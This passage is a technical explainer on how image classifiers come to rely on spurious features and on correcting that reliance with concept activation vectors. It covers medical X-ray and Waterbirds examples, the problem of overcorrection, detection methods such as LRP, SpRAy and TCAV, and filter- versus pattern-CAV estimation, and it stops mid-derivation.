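# Correcting a model's reliance on spurious correlations with concept-level explanations, and the problem of overcorrection

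## Spurious features, concepts and overcorrection

A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to assign labels to inputs, such as "pneumonia" to a chest X-ray. Training favors any pattern that predicts the label. Some of these patterns are core features, which validly determine the label, such as the clouding of a lung or the shape of a bird. Others are spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but have no valid bearing on the task, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. Researchers also call a spurious feature a shortcut, or an artifact if it is simply present in or absent from an input, like a timestamp on a photograph. Several methods can now locate a spurious feature inside a trained model and suppress it. Suppression can also weaken core features, a side effect called overcorrection.

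### How a classifier comes to rely on a shortcut

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. They measured the network's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.931 on new images from both hospitals together, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Identifying the hospital cannot help rank images within a single hospital, and much of the network's apparent skill disappeared there. Ranking patients only by their hospital's average pneumonia rate, without using the images,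 gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set.

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right on 99.95% of NIH images. One clue is a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view, which looks different from site to site. But the network did not need the token, because in a sample of NIH images divided into 49 regions each, about 36 of the regions were individually enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

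Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans* (1911) that when Hans was shown a card with a number on it, he tapped correctly 98% of the time if the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time if nobody present did. Wearing large blinders, he answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made unintentionally when the count reached the right number.

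Pfungst found the cue by removing it while keeping the task the same. Machine-learning developers seldom do this in ordinary practice. They usually take their test data from the same collection as their training data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that the test data then often contain the same spurious correlation, so accuracy stays high until the model is given data from elsewhere.

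Networks can learn the shortcut even when a core feature is also available. Delzer and Bender describe a simplicity bias, a tendency to pick up the predictive cues that are easy to fit, such as a background texture or a color cast. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) formalizes this bias in an idealized model of training, where the spurious feature has strength βˢ and the core feature has strength βᶜ. The network fits the spurious feature faster early in training if βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ. If α is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, 2α − 1 runs from 0 (agreement no better than a coin flip) to 1 (perfect agreement). The network can therefore fit a strong spurious feature with a few exceptions faster than a weaker core feature that always holds. The theorem covers only early training, but the spurious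 feature already dominates the output by the end of that stage.

### Four groups and the worst of them

With two classes and one spurious feature that is present or absent, every example falls into one of four groups. The standard illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) lists 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water.

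A classifier that predicted the class from the background alone would get 4,555 of these 4,795 images right, or 95%, but it would get every image in the two small groups wrong. On the Waterbirds test set, which splits each class evenly between the backgrounds, it would score 50%.

Average accuracy hides this failure, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) writes it as min_g Acc_g(h), where Acc_g(h) is the accuracy of classifier h on group g. Worst-group accuracy can be far below the average. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the task was to recognize blond hair and the spurious feature was being male. Standard training reached 37.8% accuracy on the worst of the four groups. Minimizing the worst group's loss during training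 raised this to 86.7%, but that method needs to know each training image's group.

### Activations, the head and a concept as a direction

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. The numbers that a chosen inner layer produces for an input x are the activations a(x). The layers after it form the model head, which turns the activations into an output, so the whole model is f(x) = head(a(x)).

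In this literature, a concept is a property that people can name, such as stripes, a collar or a water background. Concept-level methods assume that the network encodes such a property as a direction in the space of activations, so that adding a timestamp to an image moves its activations along a "timestamp" direction. A concept activation vector (CAV) is an estimate of that direction from examples with and without the concept. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) traces CAVs to work by Kim and colleagues, who used them to measure how strongly a model's output responds to a small step along the direction. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) then used CAVs to correct models, in a framework named Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC).

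A toy model makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose that the chosen layer produces two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the spurious feature, and that the head is linear:

score = 1 × core + 2 × spurious

The model predicts "waterbird" if the score is positive and "landbird" if it is negative. The core number is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the spurious number is +1 for water and −1 for land.

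| Group | Core | Spurious | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | −1 | −1 | −3 | right |
| Landbird on water | −1 | +1 | +1 | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | +1 | −1 | −1 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | +1 | +1 | +3 | right |

The core feature is present in the activations and correct in all four rows, but the head gives it too little weight. Something similar seems to hold for real networks. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* starts from the earlier finding that a model that relies on a shortcut often still has enough core features in its inner layers to do the task. In such cases, a repair can leave the early layers unchanged.

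### Why correct at the level of concepts

One remedy is to clean the data and fully retrain the model. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde et al., 2023) objects to the full retraining, and also argues that cleaning either shrinks the training set or takes an impractical amount of labor. Another remedy keeps the existing model. An annotator draws a mask over the timestamp, and further training penalizes the model for responding to the masked pixels.

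Masks fail when the spurious feature isn't confined to one part of the image. A color cast or a change in brightness affects every pixel, so the mask covers the whole image, including the core features. Dreyer and colleagues tested this on hand X-rays, from which a model had to estimate a child's bone age. They brightened some of the images from one age class, so that brightness became a shortcut. For the VGG-16 network, the mask-based correction left accuracy on brightened images unchanged at 49.8%. On CelebA, where the shortcut was a visible collar, the same method raised accuracy on images with collars from 82.8% to 91.2%. Masks would probably also fail on the hospital X-rays, since the traces of the hospital were spread over most of the image.

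A direction in activation space has no such limit, and estimating one takes only a yes-or-no label per image. Two kinds of correction use it. Projection sets the part of the activations along the CAV to a fixed value, so the head receives the same amount of the concept for every input. The gradient penalty trains the head further with an added loss that grows with the output's sensitivity to movement along the CAV. In the toy model, projection replaces the spurious number with a constant, while the gradient penalty pushes that number's weight from 2 towards 0.

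### The expected price and overcorrection

Accuracy can fall after a correction for two quite different reasons, and reports of "lost performance" often run them together.

In a slightly more realistic version of the toy model, the core number has the right sign for 85 inputs in 100, because some birds are hard to recognize. On a biased test, where the background still tracks the label as it did in training, the spurious number has the right sign for 98 in 100. Its weight of 2 means it always decides the sign of the score, so the uncorrected model is 98% accurate. A perfect correction removes the spurious number's influence and leaves only the core number, which gives 85% accuracy. This 13-point drop is expected, and the lost points are not worth recovering in a bird classifier because they came from how well the background predicted the label.

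Now suppose that the correction also disturbs the core number, so that its sign is right for only 78 inputs in 100.

| Test | Uncorrected | Perfect correction | Damaging correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background tracks the label | 98% | 85% | 78% |
| Background carries no information | 50% | 85% | 78% |

The last 7 points are overcorrection, a loss of valid predictive ability. On the first test, they are part of a 20-point drop. On the second, the model gains 28 points despite this loss, so a developer who compared it only with the uncorrected version would consider the correction a success. To detect the loss, the developer has to test the model on data where the shortcut carries no information and compare its accuracy with the 85% that the core features can support.

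Real data also show the expected tradeoff. Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided. With 9.9% pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the network's AUC was 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals. With 5% at each it was 0.739, so hospital identity had added roughly 0.16. On X-rays from a third system, in Indiana, the order reversed, with an AUC of 0.641 for the skewed training set and 0.732 for the balanced one. The networks were trained separately, with no correction applied to either, and Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia cases, so the external figures are rough. Image benchmarks show the same tradeoff. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) reports that standard training had the best average accuracy and the worst worst-group accuracy of the methods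 it compared.

Outside a toy model, nobody knows exactly how accurate the core features are on their own (the 85%), but for artifacts, accuracy on inputs without the artifact is a usable stand-in. If the spurious number is 0 when the artifact is absent and 1 when it is present, an input without the artifact gets the score 1 × core, so the uncorrected model already performs at the level of its core features. An input with the artifact gets 1 × core + 2, which is positive whatever the core number is. Dreyer and colleagues accordingly report clean accuracy, on inputs without the artifact, and biased accuracy, on inputs that all contain it. Biased accuracy therefore differs from accuracy on the biased test above, where the shortcut still helps. On the bone-age task, the uncorrected VGG-16 had a clean accuracy of 78.8% and a biased accuracy of 49.8%. A good correction should raise biased accuracy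 and leave clean accuracy unchanged. A drop in clean accuracy is the usual sign of overcorrection, but an imperfect one, because a model may also treat the absence of an artifact as evidence.

Projection passed this check on the bone-age task, where clean accuracy went from 78.8% to 78.9% and biased accuracy from 49.8% to 77.4%. On CelebA, with the same architecture and the collar as the shortcut, it reduced clean accuracy from 93.7% to 56.6% and biased accuracy from 82.8% to 60.8%. Dreyer and colleagues write that some loss of clean accuracy "can be expected", since the spurious concept may be entangled with useful ones, meaning that their directions overlap. Even if expected, that loss is overcorrection, because the shortcut was absent from the clean images and removing it should not have lowered accuracy on them.

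Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) use the word "overcorrection" in *Reactive Model Correction* and also call the effect "collateral damage". Their example is a horse detector that relies on the hurdles in show-jumping photographs. Hurdles are striped, so suppressing the hurdle direction also affects the direction for stripes, which the model needs to tell zebras from horses.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) reports overcorrection on handwritten digits whose color correlated with the label. Suppressing the color-aligned directions did not reliably help, and in some configurations it lowered worst-group accuracy. The loss of a predictive shortcut explains this drop poorly, because in the worst group color normally suggests the wrong label. Suppressing random directions did more harm, so the chosen directions did carry color, but they also carried part of the digit's shape.

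## Finding the spurious concept a model relies on

Projection and the gradient penalty both need a CAV, and a CAV needs examples labelled for the concept, so someone has to know what the spurious feature is before correction can start. In many experiments, the researchers know because they planted it. But a hospital with a trained classifier may have only the model, some images and a suspicion that something is wrong.

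The usual search has five steps:

1. Compute an explanation for each of many predictions, meaning a record of which parts of the input, or which inner features, contributed to the output.
2. Group the explanations that resemble each other.
3. Show the groups to a person, who decides whether one of them reflects a spurious feature and names it.
4. Label the samples that contain the feature, and compute a CAV from them.
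5. Test how sensitive the model's output is to movement along that CAV.

*Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) combines this search with correction and re-evaluation in a repeating cycle. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) adds data-labelling tools to the cycle and tests it on three kinds of medical image and on heart recordings.

### Relevance propagation

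Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides a model's output score among the inputs that produced it. It starts at the output and works backwards one layer at a time. Each neuron (the unit that computes one number in a layer) hands its relevance down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and feeds neuron j through the weight wᵢⱼ, its contribution is aᵢwᵢⱼ, and its relevance is

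Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

The fraction is neuron i's share of the total input to neuron j. These shares add up to 1, so in a network without constant terms the relevance in every layer adds up to the output score. Practical versions adjust the denominator because the fraction becomes very large when contributions nearly cancel.

In the toy bird classifier, where score = 1 × core + 2 × spurious, a landbird on water scores +1. LRP splits that score into relevances of −1 for the core number and +2 for the spurious one. If ripples supplied three quarters of the spurious number and a blue tint the rest, the ripples receive 1.5 and the tint 0.5. At the input, the relevances form a heatmap with one value per pixel.

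An ordinary heatmap mixes all the concepts behind a prediction. If the skin beside a mole lights up, the cause could be the mole's ragged edge or a ruler lying next to it. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) separates the concepts. It pauses the backward pass at an inner layer, sets the relevance of all but one chosen neuron in that layer to zero, and then continues to the input. The resulting heatmap shows only where that neuron's contribution came from. To find out what the neuron encodes, a developer collects the images in which it was most relevant and looks at what their heatmaps have in common.

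The same idea works for a CAV. The backward pass then starts at the inner layer with the relevances

R(x) = a(x) ∘ h

where h is the CAV and ∘ multiplies the two lists element by element. These values add up to a(x) · h, the amount of the concept in the activations, so the heatmap explains that amount instead of the class score. It can serve as a mask for the artifact, though not always a good one. In the 2025 extension, Pahde and colleagues added a black circle, like the view through a microscope, to photographs of skin lesions. The heatmaps covered only the circle's border, and so overlapped poorly with the true mask.

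### Spectral relevance analysis

Inspecting thousands of heatmaps one by one takes too long. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues published in 2019, sorts them into groups first.

1. **Heatmaps.** Compute an LRP heatmap for each of n images from one class, and bring the heatmaps to a common size.
2. **Similarity graph.** Compare every pair of heatmaps and link each one to those it most resembles. An n × n table W holds the strength of each link, with zero for no link.
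3. **Spectral embedding.** Form the matrix L = D − W, where D holds each heatmap's total link strength on its diagonal. Then use the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues as new coordinates for the heatmaps.
4. **Clusters.** Run a standard clustering algorithm on the new coordinates.

The third step works because of an identity. If v assigns a coordinate vᵢ to each heatmap, then

vᵀLv = ½ Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ (vᵢ − vⱼ)²

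This sum is small when strongly linked heatmaps have nearly the same coordinate, and the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give the coordinates that make it smallest. The eigenvalues can also be used to estimate the number of groups. A graph with three unconnected pieces has exactly three eigenvalues equal to zero, and weak links between the pieces raise some of these only slightly.

Suppose that 950 of 1,000 melanoma heatmaps center on the lesion and 50 center on a corner of the image. The 50 resemble each other much more than the rest, so they have few links to the other heatmaps in the graph and form their own cluster. SpRAy showed in this way that a classifier was using photographers' watermarks to recognize horses. The analysis has to be run on one class at a time, because otherwise the clusters may just match the classes.

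Pixel heatmaps resemble each other only if the relevance falls in similar places, so clustering them misses an artifact whose position varies between images. Clustering the relevances of an inner layer while ignoring position can find such an artifact. Pahde and colleagues compared the two methods on a ResNet50 trained on ISIC2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs. Clustering pixel heatmaps isolated the microscope circle, which is always in the same place, but scattered the images with rulers over the whole map. Those images formed a cluster only when the inner-layer relevances were used.

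A developer can also cluster neurons instead of images, placing neurons close together if their relevance rises and falls on the same images. On the same network, this revealed one outlying group of neurons for rulers and another for a bluish tint.

All these searches look for something unusual, so they work less well when the shortcut is strong. If the model uses the artifact for most of its predictions of a class, explanations that involve it are typical. For example, Pahde and colleagues added a timestamp to images of the digestive tract and static to heart recordings, and neither appeared clearly as an outlying concept. A related method that describes each class by several typical patterns of relevance can help in such cases. Artificial brightening in chest X-rays was hard to find among the neurons but easy to find with SpRAy. Pahde and colleagues detected every artifact they considered,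 but they had inserted some themselves and knew of others from earlier work on the datasets.

### From a suspicious group to a labelled concept

An outlying group may be spurious, or the model may be using a valid clinical sign that is rare. Telling the difference takes someone who knows the subject.

In hand X-rays used for estimating bone age, radiologists place a lead "L" on the plate to mark the side of the body. The dataset's makers had scaled all the hands to a similar size, which made the "L" look larger next to a small child's hand. A model could therefore estimate age from the relative size of the letter. Pahde and colleagues came across this shortcut in 2023 while viewing CRP heatmaps, and found no SpRAy cluster that matched it. Because they had not planted the shortcut, finding it is better evidence that the search works than finding a planted artifact would be. But a person still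 had to work out why a letter on an X-ray would predict age.

A cluster usually supplies only a small set of examples, while a good CAV needs more, with accurate labels. The 2025 extension starts with a rough CAV from the first few samples (the next section explains how to compute one) and gives every other sample the score

s(x) = h · a(x)

A person then inspects the samples from the highest score down and corrects their labels, and the developer recomputes the CAV. Pahde and colleagues inspected the top-scoring 1% of images with no ruler or pacemaker label and found rulers and pacemakers that the original annotators had missed. CAVs generally ranked such images better than the best single neuron did. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, since CAVs from layers near the head detected pacemakers and those from early layers did not.

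### Concept sensitivity and the TCAV score

A high s(x) means that the concept is present in the activations, but the head may ignore it. Concept sensitivity measures whether the head responds:

S(x) = ∇head(a(x)) · h

The gradient ∇head(a(x)) gives the rate at which the class score changes with each activation. Its dot product with the CAV is the sensitivity, the rate at which the score changes along the concept's direction. In the toy classifier, the gradient is (1, 2) and the spurious direction is (0, 1), so the sensitivity is 2. If a correction reduced the spurious weight to zero, the sensitivity would be 0, although the activations would still contain the background.

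The toy head is linear, so its sensitivity is the same for every input. In a real network, sensitivity varies between images and can change sign. Kim and colleagues therefore summarized it in the TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs"), the share of samples with positive sensitivity. If a step towards "water" raises the waterbird score for 90 of 100 images, the TCAV score is 0.9. A score near 1 means the concept consistently pushes the output towards the class, and a score near 0 means it consistently pushes the output away. At 0.5 the concept has no consistent direction of influence, so Pahde and colleagues report the distance from that value, |TCAV − 0.5|.

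The TCAV score uses only the sign of a concept's influence, not its size, so a concept with a barely noticeable influence can score 1. This also makes the score a weak measure of whether a correction worked. The score doesn't distinguish spurious features from core ones either. In the toy classifier, both directions score 1.

### Repeating the search after each correction

Reveal to Revise has four steps: reveal the artifact, label and locate it, correct the model, and evaluate it again. A model may have several shortcuts, so the cycle then starts over. Pahde and colleagues took a VGG-16 network trained on skin-lesion photographs through three rounds in 2023. Each round added a mask-based penalty, with automatically generated masks, and kept the earlier penalties so that the model would not relearn an old shortcut. They tracked what percentage of the relevance fell on each artifact:

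| Artifacts corrected so far | Skin marker | Band-aid | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 | 45.5 | 24.2 |
| Skin marker | 13.1 | 35.0 | 21.3 |
| Skin marker, band-aid | 12.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Skin marker, band-aid, ruler | 14.6 | 15.7 | 8.5 |

Correcting for the skin marker also reduced the band-aid's share by about 10 points, before any correction for band-aids. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the network's features for the two were not independent. This entanglement was helpful here because both features were spurious. After they corrected for band-aids, the band-aid images no longer formed a cluster in SpRAy.

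The gains in accuracy were smaller. Biased accuracy, measured on test images with the artifacts pasted in, rose from 71.5% to 74.5% for band-aids and from 68.7% to 71.8% for rulers. Accuracy on the original test images barely changed, from 80.1% to 79.9%. The remaining gap between biased and original accuracy is hard to interpret because a pasted band-aid can cover part of the lesion.

Knowing which artifact a model relies on does not guarantee that the reliance can be corrected. Pahde and colleagues also inserted a line of text into some training images of one class, which reduced the same architecture's biased accuracy to 19.1%. Only the mask-based penalty raised it substantially, to 32.4%. They conclude that the artifact's signal was too strong to correct by retraining only the last layers.

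### Working backwards from a mistake

The search can also begin with an image that the model got wrong. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) looks for concepts that would correct the answer if added to or removed from the image. If a model mistakes a zebra for an African hunting dog, the explanation might be that the image needs more "stripes" and less "polka dots".

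They first built a bank of 170 concepts, such as snow, mirrors, stripes and blur, and computed a CAV for each from 100 images with the concept and 100 without. They kept the 168 CAVs that could recognize their own concept with at least 70% accuracy. For a misclassified image x with true class y, the method then looks for a list of weights w that minimizes

loss(y, head(a(x) + Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ)) + α|w|₁ + β|w|₂

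Here cᵢ is the CAV of concept i, scaled so that wᵢ = 1 adds the largest amount of the concept seen in the data. The loss term favors weights that correct the answer. The other two terms keep the weights small and most of them near zero, so the explanation includes only a few concepts. Limits on each weight rule out unrealistic changes, such as adding water to an image that already contains it. A large positive weight means that the concept's absence contributed to the error, and a large negative weight means that its presence did.

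To test the method, Abid and colleagues trained models in 20 scenarios with five kinds of animal, and in each scenario one animal always appeared with the same companion concept. In one scenario, every training image of a dog included snow, and the model recognized 76% of dogs in snow but only 12% of dogs elsewhere. When models misclassified an animal shown without its companion concept, the method ranked that concept among its top three explanations 95% of the time on average. The figure was 4% for a control model trained without the planted correlation. Ranking concepts by their sensitivity S(x) on a single image found the companion only 0.3% of the time, though Abid and colleagues note that S(x) was meant for summarizing many images. The method still worked in most scenarios when only about 20% of the animal's training images contained the companion.

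However, the planted concept was always in the bank. When Abid and colleagues removed "bed", the top explanations for the dog-and-bed model were sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle and headboard. A developer could probably guess "bed" from that list. When they removed "snow", the top explanations were mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight, which make "snow" much harder to guess. They regard such lists as useful hints.

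### How the list of concepts changes the explanation

*Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) shows that a badly chosen list of concepts can also produce confident wrong answers. The explanations it studies express the model's output as a weighted sum of concept scores and treat each weight as that concept's importance.

Testing too many concepts can hide the one the model relies on. Suppose one concept fully determines the output, the rest are irrelevant, and the concept activation vectors (CAVs) contain some random error. Each irrelevant concept then has a small chance of seeming important by accident. Piratla and colleagues prove that, in this case, the probability that the right concept ranks first falls exponentially as irrelevant concepts are added.

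A list can also lack the concept that matters. Let the output depend only on a direction u, and let the list contain two concepts that are almost entirely about an unrelated direction v:

c₁ = 0.02u + 0.98v
c₂ = 0.01u + 0.99v

Both concepts are irrelevant and should get an importance near zero. But an ordinary regression can give them enormous weights, because 99c₁ − 98c₂ reproduces the output exactly: the two large v parts cancel and leave u.

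As a remedy, Piratla and colleagues propose estimating the error in each concept's score and pulling the concept's weight towards zero more strongly where the error is larger. In the two-concept example, this gives importances of 0.01 or less. The method needs only a name for each concept, because it takes the scores from CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text matches an image.

An explanation also depends on the images used to compute it. Piratla and colleagues explained one scene classifier with two different image collections and compared each concept's importance, scaled from 0 to 1 by rank. The importances differed by 0.41 on average with TCAV and by 0.19 with their own method, partly because a concept may be common in one collection and rare in the other. Their method assigns almost no importance to a concept that is missing from the images, so a low score can mean either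 that the model ignores the concept or that the images don't contain it.

A long list of words can still be useful if the method is good. Piratla and colleagues tested their method on an off-the-shelf image classifier with a list of 2,020 words, and looked at 40 classes with a known spurious feature, such as a door for the class "doormat". The method ranked the feature in the top 10 words for 25 classes and in the top 50 for 36. A developer who did not already know the feature would have to pick it out of those 50 words, and Piratla and colleagues give only anecdotal evidence on how many of the others were false leads.

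### Can explanations reveal a feature nobody suspects?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether such explanations can reveal a spurious signal that the user doesn't already know about. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognize dog breeds, adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to training images from a single class. To check whether a model relied on the added signal, they put it in images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class associated with the signal. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% switched and "normal" if fewer than 10% did.

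They then compared heatmaps, using a measure of visual similarity on which they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. For the tag in the bone-age task, four heatmap methods gave these results:

- On tagged images, the spurious model's heatmaps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. Someone who already suspected the tag could confirm it.
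- The normal model's heatmaps on tagged images also resembled that ideal heatmap, at 0.46 to 0.61, although this model did not rely on the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut.
- On images without a tag, the spurious and normal models' heatmaps had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the untagged images that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown signal. The low similarity for three of the methods suggests a narrower conclusion, that the shortcut did change the heatmaps but a developer would have no normal model to compare them with and would see no tag in the image. The heatmap methods were unreliable on every measure for the blurred background.

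When Adebayo and colleagues tested the spurious concepts by name, TCAV identified reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When they tested only ordinary clinical concepts, they found no significant difference between the TCAV scores of spurious and normal models.

They also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Each participant judged a dog-breed classifier with one type of explanation or none, and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been told about possible spurious signals. The median ratings were:

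| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had TCAV and knew about possible signals rejected the spurious model. Among those who did not know, heatmaps and TCAV lowered the median score from 4 for the normal model to 3 for the spurious one, which indicates hesitation.

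None of the methods in this study groups explanations across a whole dataset as SpRAy does, so the results do not show whether grouping would have exposed the tag. A cluster of tagged images would at least show the tag to whoever inspected it, but a blurred background would be harder to recognize even in a cluster.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, 2022) reply that explanations can contain the evidence even if people fail to see it. They replaced the human judge with a classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. For each artifact, they trained 100 models of each kind on simple images of shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. The divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, and guessing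 would score 0.5.

On one of the two image sets, heatmaps scored between 0.987 and 1.00. They scored at least 0.984 even on images that lacked the artifact and belonged to a class it had never appeared with. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the heatmaps for those images that would alert a person. On the other set, heatmaps scored between 0.717 and 0.831. A concept-based method other than TCAV scored between 0.569 and 0.744 across both sets, and did best on images that contained the artifact.

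This answers only part of the objection. The classifier needed 70 models that relied on the artifact and 70 that did not, and a developer can train such models only for an artifact they already suspect.

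## Estimating the direction of a concept

Once a developer has labelled which images contain an artifact, there are two common ways to turn those labels into a CAV, and they can produce very different directions from the same images.

### The filter-CAV and the pattern-CAV

Both methods start with the activations a(xᵢ) of some images and a label tᵢ for each, which is +1 if the image contains the concept and −1 if it doesn't.

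The older method trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations, and takes the classifier's weights as the CAV. The result is a filter-CAV. Most researchers use a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the two sets. The formula is simplest for ridge regression, another common choice:

minimize over h and b: Σᵢ (tᵢ − h · a(xᵢ) − b)² + ρ|h|²

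Here h is the list of weights, b is a constant, and ρ controls how strongly the last term keeps the weights small.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed the pattern-CAV as a replacement. It reverses the regression and predicts the activations from the label:

minimize over h and b: Σᵢ |a(xᵢ) − tᵢh − b|²

In this version b holds one constant per activation. Each activation can be solved separately, and the solution is

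h = cov[a, t] / σₜ²

which is the covariance of each activation with the label, divided by the variance of the label. With only two label values, this reduces to something even simpler. If p is the share of images with the concept, and m⁺ and m⁻ are the average activations with and without it, the covariance is 2p(1 − p)(m⁺ − m⁻) and the variance is 4p(1 − p). So

h = ½(m⁺ − m⁻)

The pattern-CAV points from the average image without the concept to the average image with it. Dreyer and colleagues call it a signal-CAV and don't divide by the variance, which changes its length but not its direction.

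### Why the best separating direction can point elsewhere

A classifier's weights specify how to predict the concept from the activations, but a correction requires knowing how the activations change when the concept appears. The weights and this change can differ even when the activations consist of only two numbers.

Suppose that the concept adds t to the first activation, and that both activations also contain some unrelated noise n, so the layer produces (t + n, n). Four images might look like this:

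| Concept t | Noise n | Activations (t + n, n) | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +3 | (4, 3) | +1 |
| +1 | −3 | (−2, −3) | +1 |
| −1 | +3 | (2, 3) | −1 |
| −1 | −3 | (−4, −3) | −1 |

The sign of the first activation matches the concept in only two of the four images, because the noise is larger than the signal. Subtracting the second activation cancels the noise, so the sign of the difference matches the concept in all four. A classifier therefore learns the weights (1, −1).

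But adding the concept to an image changes only the first activation, so the true direction is (1, 0). The pattern-CAV finds this direction because the average activations are (1, 0) with the concept and (−1, 0) without it, and half the difference is (1, 0). The usual measure of agreement between two directions is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine similarity of (1, −1) and (1, 0) is 1/√2, or about 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 45°. Suppressing (1, −1) would also change the second activation, which the concept doesn't affect.

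"Noise" here means everything unrelated to the concept label. In a real network, that includes all the other concepts the network encodes, so n could be lighting or skin color.

Brain-imaging researchers face the same problem when they want to know which signals are related to a behavior. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses nearly the same example, with two brain connections that together predict a behavior perfectly although one carries only noise. The standard remedy, from a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues, converts the weights into a pattern. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* describes the conversion as multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data and dividing by the variance of the target. In the table above, the variances of the two activations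 are 10 and 9 and their covariance is 9, so the weights (1, −1) become (10 − 9, 9 − 9) = (1, 0).

Pahde and colleagues prove a more general version. The concept again lies along the first activation. One source of noise, with variance 1, runs along a line at an angle τ to the second activation's axis, and there is additional noise of variance σ² in every direction. The weights with the least noise in their output are then proportional to

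(1, −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ))

and classifiers prefer them to the true direction (1, 0). With τ = 45° and σ² = 0.1, they are (1, −0.83), which is 40° off. With σ² = 1 they are (1, −0.33), which is 18° off, because there is less to gain from cancelling one source of noise when the rest is large. The error disappears only if the first source runs exactly along the concept's direction or at right angles to it.

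The filter-CAV's accuracy also depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose the concept's direction is (1, 1) and a logistic regression without a penalty finds it correctly. If the first activation is then multiplied by 10, the concept's direction becomes (10, 1), and so does the pattern-CAV. But the retrained regression makes the same predictions with a tenth of the weight on the first activation, so the filter-CAV becomes (0.1, 1). Its cosine with the concept's new direction is 0.20, down from 1 before the change. Rescaling the activations to a common range before training reduces this problem, though Pahde and colleagues note that researchers often skip this step.

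### When the concept tracks the class

The pattern-CAV is accurate only if everything else in the activations is uncorrelated with the concept label. A spurious feature violates this condition because it is, by definition, correlated with the class.

Take the toy bird classifier, whose two activations are now (y, t), with y for the class of bird and t for the background. Both have the same variance and their correlation is 0.8. This would happen, for example, if the two classes were equally common and 90% of each were on their usual background. The true direction of the background is (0, 1). The pattern-CAV over all images is

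(cov[y, t] / σₜ², cov[t, t] / σₜ²) = (0.8, 1)

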